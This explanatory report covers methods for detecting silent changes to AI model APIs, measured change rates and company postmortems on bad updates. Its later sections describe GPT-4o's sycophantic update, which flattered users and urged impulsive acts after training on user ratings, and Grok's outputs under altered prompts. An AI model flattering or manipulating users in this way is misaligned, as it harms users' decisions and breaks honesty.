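| "It" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 | −0.505 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.59, −0.61 | −0.605 | 0.100 |
| "You" | −1.20, −1.17, −1.22, −1.19 | −1.195 | −1.00, −1.03, −0.99, −1.02 | −1.010 | 0.185 |

S is the mean of 0.100 and 0.185, or about 0.14. There are 70 ways to split eight readings into two groups of four. Only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference this large, because every other split mixes June readings with July ones. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so the change is significant at the 5% level.

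The probability that the model would start its answer with "It" fell from 60% to 55%. Someone who could see only the text would need more than a thousand answers from each month to detect that drop reliably, but eight requests were enough with logprobs.

A meaningless prompt can reveal a change in, say, medical advice because fine-tuning or quantizing a model usually changes weights throughout the network, which slightly alters its response to almost everything. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test detected the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia text. Chauvin and colleagues also tried prompts of up to 33 tokens, but these improved detection by only about one percentage point over the single letter.

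### How small a change it can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of a model. It fine-tunes some copies for between 1 and 512 steps, with one conversation per step. In others, it deletes a share of the weights, starting at one in 1,024, or adds random noise to them. The team applied TinyChange to five open models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights and compared three methods, including Model Equality Testing and a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark.

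| Method | Score on TinyChange | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The score is the probability that a method rates a changed copy as more different from the original than an unchanged copy, so random guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for sampling GPT-4.1 once an hour. Logprob tracking is about a thousand times cheaper than Model Equality Testing because each sample takes one very short request instead of 25 requests with 50 tokens of output each.

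Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It could also reliably detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions were reliable only once one in 16 had been deleted, and Model Equality Testing only once half had. The algebra questions did fairly well overall, but their cost of $332 a year makes them a poor choice for frequent monitoring.

All three methods detected LoRA fine-tuning poorly. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, and one step of it changed the smallest Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, which probably explains why. The experiments used models far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The method should work on larger models for the same reasons, but its exact sensitivity on them is unknown.

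### Border Inputs

Most APIs don't return logprobs. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got responses from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, and only 164 (23%) returned logprobs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a second method that needs only the output text. It uses what they call Border Inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

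The method works because a near-tie is very fragile at low temperature. Suppose that only tokens A and B have a realistic chance, that g is A's lead over B in the model's scores, and that T is the temperature. The sampling formula given earlier then simplifies to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

If A and B are exactly tied, each has a 50% chance at any temperature above zero. If an update then raises A's score by 0.01, A's chance at temperature 1 rises to 50.25%, and detecting this from text would take more than 600,000 answers from before the update and as many from after it. At temperature 0.001, the same update raises A's chance to 99.995%. A prompt that used to get a mixture of A and B now gets A nearly every time, so a few requests are enough to see the difference.

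The same update would be invisible if A had started with a lead of 1, because at temperature 0.001 A would have won practically every time both before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result for small changes, using a signal-to-noise ratio that determines how easy a change is to detect. With two tokens it comes to

SNR² = p(1 − p) × d² / T²

where p is A's probability and d measures how strongly the update moves the gap between the two scores. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero. At very low temperatures, then, a prompt is either extremely sensitive to small changes or useless for detecting them.

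Exact ties are common, although in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to run-to-run noise in the servers. To find Border Inputs, their program sends up to several thousand very short prompts, three times each, at temperature 0, and keeps those that get more than one answer. If a prompt is split 50–50, three requests will produce both answers 75% of the time. The team found at least one Border Input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints.

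The monitor picks five of these prompts and sends each one 50 times as a baseline. In each later check, it sends each prompt three times, for a total of 15 requests. It compares the results using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's share. If the baseline was 25 A's and 25 B's, a later result of A, A, B has a distance of 0.17, while A, A, A has a distance of 0.5. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to such a prompt a quarter of the time, so a result like this on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. It would do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

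On nine open models from TinyChange, this method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. A version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature 0 scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. A Border Input that worked on one endpoint was hardly more likely than any other prompt to work on a different model. If a host swaps the model, the ties will therefore probably disappear, but the tester may then have to find new Border Inputs.

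At many providers, near-ties behave differently at temperature 0 than at temperatures very close to it, though they should behave almost identically. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, suspects that providers have special code for temperature 0 but doesn't think this fully explains the difference. Editing such code might set off an alarm even though customers using normal temperatures would see no change.

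### Thirty-seven changes in 42.8 endpoint-years

In the second half of 2025, the team ran logprob tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They queried each endpoint hourly and compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24. Tracking totaled 42.8 endpoint-years, an average of about 83 days per endpoint. They found 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint-year.

| Provider | Changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per year | Endpoints |
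|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

If changes arrive independently at a constant rate, 37 changes in 42.8 years are consistent with a true rate between 0.6 and 1.2 a year. The real uncertainty is greater because all 37 were clustered on 29 endpoints, while the other 160 had none. Two were on free versions of models whose paid versions also changed, so each pair of free and paid changes may well reflect a single event.

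Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 per endpoint per year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, or about 1.1. Customers who choose an open model because its weights can't change may therefore get less stability than they expect, unless they run it privately.

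Even for a closed model, whether an endpoint changes can depend on the host. Between June and December 2025, the team detected a change in a GPT-4o endpoint on Azure but none in OpenAI's own gpt-4o-2024-08-06 endpoint.

### What zero changes at OpenAI means

Finding no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years doesn't show that OpenAI never changes its API models. If changes arrive at random at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 years is e^(−6.9r). That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.43:

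r = −ln(0.05) / 6.9 ≈ 3.0 / 6.9 ≈ 0.43

At 95% confidence, OpenAI's true rate could therefore be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint a year, or one every 28 months. But if its endpoints had changed at the overall average of 0.86 a year, the chance of seeing no changes would have been below 0.3%, so they were probably more stable than most.

The limit applies only to changes large enough for the logprob monitor to flag. Facchini's study of GPT-4.1, described above, found a shift between September 2025 and September 2026, which could have happened after the monitoring ended or been too small to flag.

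Chauvin and colleagues set very strict thresholds because they had no independent record of real changes to check against and wanted to avoid false alarms. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the worked example, with an S of 0.14, was statistically significant but wouldn't have counted. The 0.86 is therefore probably too low as an estimate of all lasting changes, though a few of the 37 could still be false alarms.

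### What the providers said

In June and July 2025, the team asked some of the providers about changes it had detected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius both said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change.

Some of the data give clues about what changed. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts text to tokens and back. On a Crusoe endpoint serving DeepSeek R1, a different token became the most likely reply to "x". That change looks more substantial, but the logprobs alone can't show whether Crusoe replaced the model or changed the software that runs it.

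### Eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days

The field test of Border Inputs checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026. The team counted a change only if the average distance from the baseline stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then stayed above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition.

Fifty-three endpoints watched for 23 days make 3.3 endpoint-years, so eight changes come to about 2.4 per endpoint per year. But under the four-day rule, changes too close to the start or end of the period, such as on day 2 or day 21, could not have counted, so only about 15 of the 23 days were usable. That reduces the tracking time to 2.2 endpoint-years and raises the estimate to about 3.7 changes per endpoint per year. Because there were so few changes, the 95% interval for the higher estimate is wide, from about 1.6 to 7.2.

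Together AI's public change log confirms one of the eight. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Because the change was listed, it wasn't a silent update as defined here, although a customer whose program kept requesting the old name could easily have missed it. The test had flagged the endpoint from its output alone, which is good evidence that the method works.

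Two more of the eight involved DeepSeek-V3-0324, hosted by Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar swap. This is a guess, because Together AI's notice doesn't cover what its competitors did.

The Border Input estimate is about three or four times the logprob one. Chance could explain part of the gap. The two studies also covered different endpoints in different months, and the logprob study had a stricter threshold. Three weeks that included a round of model retirements may also not be typical of a whole year. For hosted open-weight and low-priced models, a rate of one to four detectable changes per endpoint per year seems reasonable. The data don't support a more precise figure, and this range shouldn't be applied to OpenAI's own API, where the logprob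 study points to a lower rate.

### A public tracker

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a third monitoring system with published results, Stability Monitor, which takes a "fingerprint" of an endpoint every few hours. Each fingerprint uses 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. The program converts the first token of each reply into a vector (a list of numbers representing the token) and compares the vectors with those in a baseline fingerprint. It adds up the evidence over successive fingerprints, and when the total passes a threshold, it records a change and starts a new baseline.

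This takes far more requests than the 15 needed for a Border Input check, but the same prompts work on every endpoint, so testers can compare hosts and don't need new prompts after a change.

The team tested the system by making unannounced changes to a model on their own server. The system detected a new model family, a newer version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization on the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints, or about 18 hours, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms.

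Project VAIL, where most of the team work, publishes the results on a website called Stability Arena. The site shows how many changes the system has recorded at each endpoint and how much each host differs from others serving the same model. According to Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting*, the site covers leading models at AI labs, large cloud companies, specialist hosts and routers such as OpenRouter. The organization calls it an early map of the field and "not a report card".

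Chauvin's team were also still monitoring APIs when he wrote his summary of the two methods, and he said a website with live results was in progress. Leshin and colleagues mention another kind of tracker, MarginLab's record of Claude Code's performance. Trackers like this, which repeat tasks, can show whether a product has got worse. The token-based methods can't show this, but they usually cost much less to run.

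Stability Monitor's results show how much a change rate depends on what counts as a change. In November 2025 it monitored several hosts of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while nearly every fingerprint at DeepInfra triggered a change alarm. DeepInfra may have been sending requests to a mix of machines or configurations that varied between fingerprints. It is unlikely to have replaced the model several times a day, yet counting each alarm as an update would give a rate of more than a thousand a year. The strict thresholds in the other two studies exclude most of this kind of instability, although customers experience it.

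### New models and new graphics cards

None of these methods can identify what changed. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at Parasail, another host. Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. From outside, the move looked the same as a model update, and most users probably wouldn't have noticed any difference in the answers.

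Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause, because it can affect whether others can reproduce a result. That is reasonable for researchers who need exact reproducibility. But for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's advice on ibuprofen is still safe, an alarm is mainly a reason to run a proper test. The team likewise recommend running a cheap monitor constantly and investigating more fully when it detects something. The rates above therefore don't measure how often a model became better, worse or less safe.

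A monitor can also miss important changes because it looks only at the first token. For example, it could overlook a setting that shortens answers without changing how they begin. Huang documents a related change in the Claude 4.6 model mentioned earlier. With effort set to low, the model used its thinking mode on 59% of requests in June but later did not use it at all. A monitor that sends "x" with reasoning turned off might well have detected nothing unusual.

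The Border Input method is also harder to use on reasoning models, because the first token they produce is part of their reasoning. It couldn't be used on two of OpenAI's open models on Amazon's Bedrock service, where this reasoning was hidden.

### Endpoints that monitors cannot reach

The two field studies provide little evidence about the most capable models. The endpoints in the Border Input study cost an average of $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, although they included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The ten providers in the logprob study did not include Anthropic.

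Neither study covers consumer apps, which don't return logprobs or let users set the temperature. OpenAI announced at least eleven changes to existing ChatGPT models in a year, as counted earlier, so the upper limit of 0.43 changes a year for its API doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

Providers can also restrict the requests that monitors depend on. On September 24, 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, but still accepted them through its own API. There is no evidence that OpenAI was trying to stop monitoring. Requesting 16 tokens instead of one would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to only about $1.70.

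Limits on temperature are more serious, because the Border Input method depends on setting the temperature at or near zero. Users can't do this on some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra. At temperature 1, the small update in the earlier example would take hundreds of thousands of requests to detect. The method therefore can't be used as published on those models, and logprob tracking can't replace it unless the provider returns logprobs.

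A provider that wanted to hide a change could try to recognize monitoring requests and answer them from the old model or from stored results. Hourly requests containing the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues think providers are unlikely to do this, since it could produce inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the company's reputation more than an undisclosed update. Border Inputs differ from one endpoint to another, which should make them harder to recognize.

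### When only some requests go to another model

Someone who sells access to a model may have a financial reason to send some requests to a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution", as opposed to "substitution", in which every request goes to a different model. Dilution is harder to detect because most of the answers still come from the advertised model. Several methods published in 2026 try to detect it from the text of the answers alone.

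*KBF* (2026) tests endpoints with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in what they get right, and compares the answers with those from the developer's official API. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms. In simulations, it detected dilution 95% of the time when as few as 15% of requests went to another model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a problem that affects all such tests. Honest hosts run the same model in slightly different ways, so a test that treats every difference as evidence of cheating will wrongly flag some of them. The researchers collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest endpoints serving two open models. The false-alarm rate was below 7% at each of these endpoints. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations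 tested.

These tests need a trusted reference, so they are of little use when the developer itself changes the model behind its official API. A customer can check a reseller's answers against those from OpenAI's or Anthropic's own API, but can check that API only against its earlier answers. For closed models, someone therefore has to collect answers before the change happens.

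## Company reports on updates that went wrong

Outside monitoring can show that a model changed, but it rarely shows why. Companies can check their own records, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published explanations after bad updates. Most of these explanations give dates, so outsiders can work out how long a harmful change stayed live and how long users waited to hear about it.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

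On April 23, 2026, Anthropic explained why its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping product changes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes also affected Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

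Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box inside the product, so it wasn't a silent update. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7.

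The second change, on March 26, was meant to make resuming a session after more than an hour's break faster and cheaper. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why the model made each edit. After a long break, the server no longer has a cached copy of the conversation and must reprocess all of it, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back. But a bug made the program keep dropping it at every later turn. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early.

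This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. It later had its models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code with the relevant background, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

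The third change came on April 16, with the release of Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

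A drop that small is easy to miss. By the formula given earlier, reliably detecting a fall of 3 percentage points from an 80% success rate takes about 2,800 independent tasks per prompt version. Running the same tasks on both versions lowers the number, but nobody could measure such a drop from a few days of ordinary work.

### Why three changes looked like random decline

For the first 22 days, only the lower default effort was in force. The reasoning bug then overlapped with it for 12 days and continued alone for another three. None of the three changes was active from April 10 to April 16, and the length limit was then in force for four days. No single date explained all the complaints.

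The changes also affected different people. The first did not affect programmers who had already set the effort to high. People triggered the reasoning bug only if they left a session open during a break, such as a long lunch. People who tried Opus 4.7 on its first day got the length limit with it, so they had never used the model without the limit.

Problems like these are hard to see in averages. If a bug affects 10% of sessions and lowers their success rate by 20 points, the overall success rate falls by only 2 points. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". The company began investigating reports in early March but had trouble telling them from normal variation in user feedback, and at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

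Outside monitoring of the Claude API would not have found any of the three faults, because they were all in the software between the user and the API. The best outside evidence came from a customer's records. Rentier Digital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* (2026) reports that an AI director at the chipmaker AMD published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on April 2, while the first two changes were active. LeadDev identifies the director as Stella Laurenzo, who argued that Anthropic had fundamentally changed how Claude Code works.

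Anthropic gave its full explanation 21 days after that analysis and 50 days after the first change. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers said they had canceled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

### Three faults on Claude's servers, August and September 2025

Anthropic had dealt with a similar problem the previous summer. Some users complained about Claude's answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It started investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. In its report of September 17, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic attributed the problem to three faults in the systems that serve the models.

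On August 5, a routing error at Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

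About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, although the error affected at most 16% of requests. The share of users can be higher than the share of requests because each user sends many messages. If each message had an independent 1% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 36 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error. The actual errors weren't independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. As a result, some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

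At its original rate, the error would have been almost impossible to detect with a benchmark. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, the success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Detecting a drop from 80% to 79.2% takes about 39,000 tasks per version. A monitor sending one request an hour would have reached the wrong server about once every five days.

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

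The third fault, which Anthropic introduced at about the same time, had the opposite effect and sometimes removed the most likely token. Before choosing a token, the server narrows the candidates to the most probable ones. Anthropic did this with a fast, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. If the server drops a token that has a 90% probability, the next token has to come from candidates that together had only a 10% chance.

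An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault. Anthropic added it in December 2024 for a bug that occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround. That exposed the faulty approximation. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method. It warned that this could slightly change which unlikely words the model considers, so the fix may also have altered some answers.

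The faults affected customers differently depending on where they bought access to Claude. At its peak, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but only 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The two TPU faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Researchers testing Sonnet 4 that week could therefore have got different results under the same model name, depending on which service they used.

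The early public notices were incomplete. A September 9 entry in Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes the routing error and the missing tokens as resolved. Three days later Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models, and it did not finish rolling out the routing fix until September 18. The entry doesn't cover the corrupted output. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) notes that the company had previously reported bugs affecting Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, which fits the dates of the corrupted output.

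Anthropic gave several reasons why it took so long to find the problems. Its tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The company also had no good way to match complaints with recent changes to its servers, so when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Mike Hearn, commenting on Hacker News, was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chips was worth it.

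### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI's best-known bad update was a retrained version of GPT-4o, which it began rolling out in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished rolling out the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

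By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday, April 29, according to a thread on its community forum. In that post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It didn't disclose until May 2 that some of its own testers had been uneasy about the model.

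The update had done well on most of the tests OpenAI ran before launch. Its results were generally good on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people given the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users do something harmful, and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

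Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The problem probably arose during reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers on several criteria, such as whether they are correct, safe and well liked, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Adding a score also reduces the influence of the others. For example, if a score that discourages flattery made up half of the total, adding another of equal weight would cut its share to a third. OpenAI didn't publish the real weights.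 Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. The model kept the same name throughout. It's unclear whether the five include the April update.

### Grok's altered prompts

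xAI's cases moved faster. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to the company statement that Gizmodo quotes. For a few hours that Wednesday, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One of them, reported in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), was about a baseball player's statistics.

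xAI published its explanation on Thursday night. It called the edit unauthorized and said that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. Grok had also questioned the historical death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

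In the third incident, in July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from Grok's system prompt on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material from its training data. xAI blamed this incident on a bad update, not a rogue employee.

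Grok's failures were easy to spot because it posted its replies publicly on X, where anyone could see dozens of different users getting the same strange answers. Claude Code's users worked in private and could see only their own sessions.

### How long the faults lasted

The table covers changes with a known start date and counts days from that date. It includes two OpenAI faults described earlier: the accidental cut to GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time and the image-processing fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. "Detected" means the company had recognized a problem, even if it didn't yet know the cause. The companies rarely give that date, so many figures are upper limits.

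| Change | Start | Detected | Reversed or fixed | Explained publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Apr 24, 2025 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok's May prompt | May 14, 2025 | 1 or less | 1 or less | 1 |
| Claude routing error | Aug 5, 2025 | About 3 weeks | 30, or 44 for the full rollout | 35 |
| Claude corrupted output | Aug 25, 2025 | 8 or less | 8 | 23 or less |
| Claude missing tokens | Aug 25, 2025 | 10 or less | 10 to 18, depending on the model | 15 |
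| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking | Jan 10, 2026 | 25 or less | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Code default effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Within days | 34 | 50 |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | 15 or less | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Code length limit | Apr 16, 2026 | 4 or less | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-6 image fault | Sep 22, 2026 | 3 or less | 3 | 3 |

For the change to default effort, the 50 days are counted to the report in which Anthropic called it a mistake, because the company had already announced the change itself at the start. The median fault lasted about 12 days and the median wait for an explanation was 19 days, using the longer figure where the table gives two. These medians are rough because there are only ten faults, and several come from the same incidents.

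Companies usually didn't tell users what had caused a fault until after they had fixed it. Occasional outside tests would have missed many of these faults. A tester who checks once a month has about a 13% chance of testing during a four-day fault and a 50% chance during a 15-day one.

### User complaints as evidence

In both of Anthropic's cases, users complained before the company found the faults, and Grok's users noticed the May prompt change within hours. In 2026, people were complaining about Claude Code while Anthropic's tests still showed nothing wrong. Companies and researchers therefore shouldn't dismiss complaints just because a benchmark score hasn't changed.

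But people also complain when nothing has changed. An unchanged model gives different answers to the same question, and someone who has just read that Claude is getting worse will probably pay more attention to its next mistake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a service has a serious fault in 5% of weeks. Complaints surge in 80% of the weeks with a fault and in 20% of the weeks without one. The chance that a surge reflects a real fault is then

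0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

That is more than three times the starting probability, which justifies an investigation, but most surges would still be false alarms.

Specific complaints are much stronger evidence of a fault, because ordinary randomness hardly ever does something like put Thai characters in an English answer. If reports like that surfaced in only 1% of the weeks without a fault, seeing them would raise the chance of a real fault to 81%. Anthropic credited detailed community reports with helping it isolate the 2025 bugs, and in 2026 it thanked people who had sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted reproducible examples online.

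Laurenzo's analysis was useful for a similar reason, since thousands of saved sessions are much harder to dismiss than an impression. Rentier Digital's claim that AMD caught the problem before Anthropic did is only partly right. When the analysis appeared, Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March and had itself announced the lower effort setting, but it had not yet fixed the week-old reasoning bug.

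Users are less reliable about causes, and often suspect that companies secretly weaken their models when demand is high. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and attributed the complaints entirely to bugs. Outsiders can't check this, but the details of the three faults make it plausible.

The 2026 episode is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote then that it never intentionally degrades its models, yet it had knowingly chosen a default effort setting that was slightly less capable in its own tests, because it was faster and used less of customers' allowances. The model hadn't changed, and users could switch back to high effort. But customers who felt that Claude Code had become less intelligent after March 4 were right, as were those who suspected a deliberate decision.

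A lack of complaints doesn't prove that an update is harmless. People who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its launch liked it, and a user whose bad decision gets enthusiastic support may have no reason to click the thumbs-down button. Users are therefore more likely to report faults that get in their way, such as broken code, than harm that feels pleasant.

### Faults without a report

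Companies write these reports after failures that many people have noticed. Anthropic said in its 2025 report, as quoted by Willison, that it didn't typically share so much technical detail but that the scope and complexity of the problems justified it. Apart from any legal duty to report an incident, companies decide what to disclose, and smaller faults may get a line in a change log or no mention at all.

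The reports can't be used to calculate what share of updates go wrong, because companies don't write postmortems for updates that worked as intended or for faults that nobody noticed. The durations in the table could also be biased in either direction. Leaving out minor faults that engineers fixed within an hour makes the typical fault look longer than it is, while leaving out faults that are still undiscovered makes it look shorter. Anthropic accounts for six of the ten rows partly because it published two unusually thorough reports, so the lack of cases from Google or Meta doesn't show that their updates go wrong less often.

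The reports also make internal testing look worse than it is, because faults that testers catch before launch are rarely made public. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back before launch, is an exception. Automated monitoring can also catch faults soon after launch, as it did with the o4-mini snapshot that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025.

### What the companies promised

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, even "subtle" ones, and to explain their known limitations.

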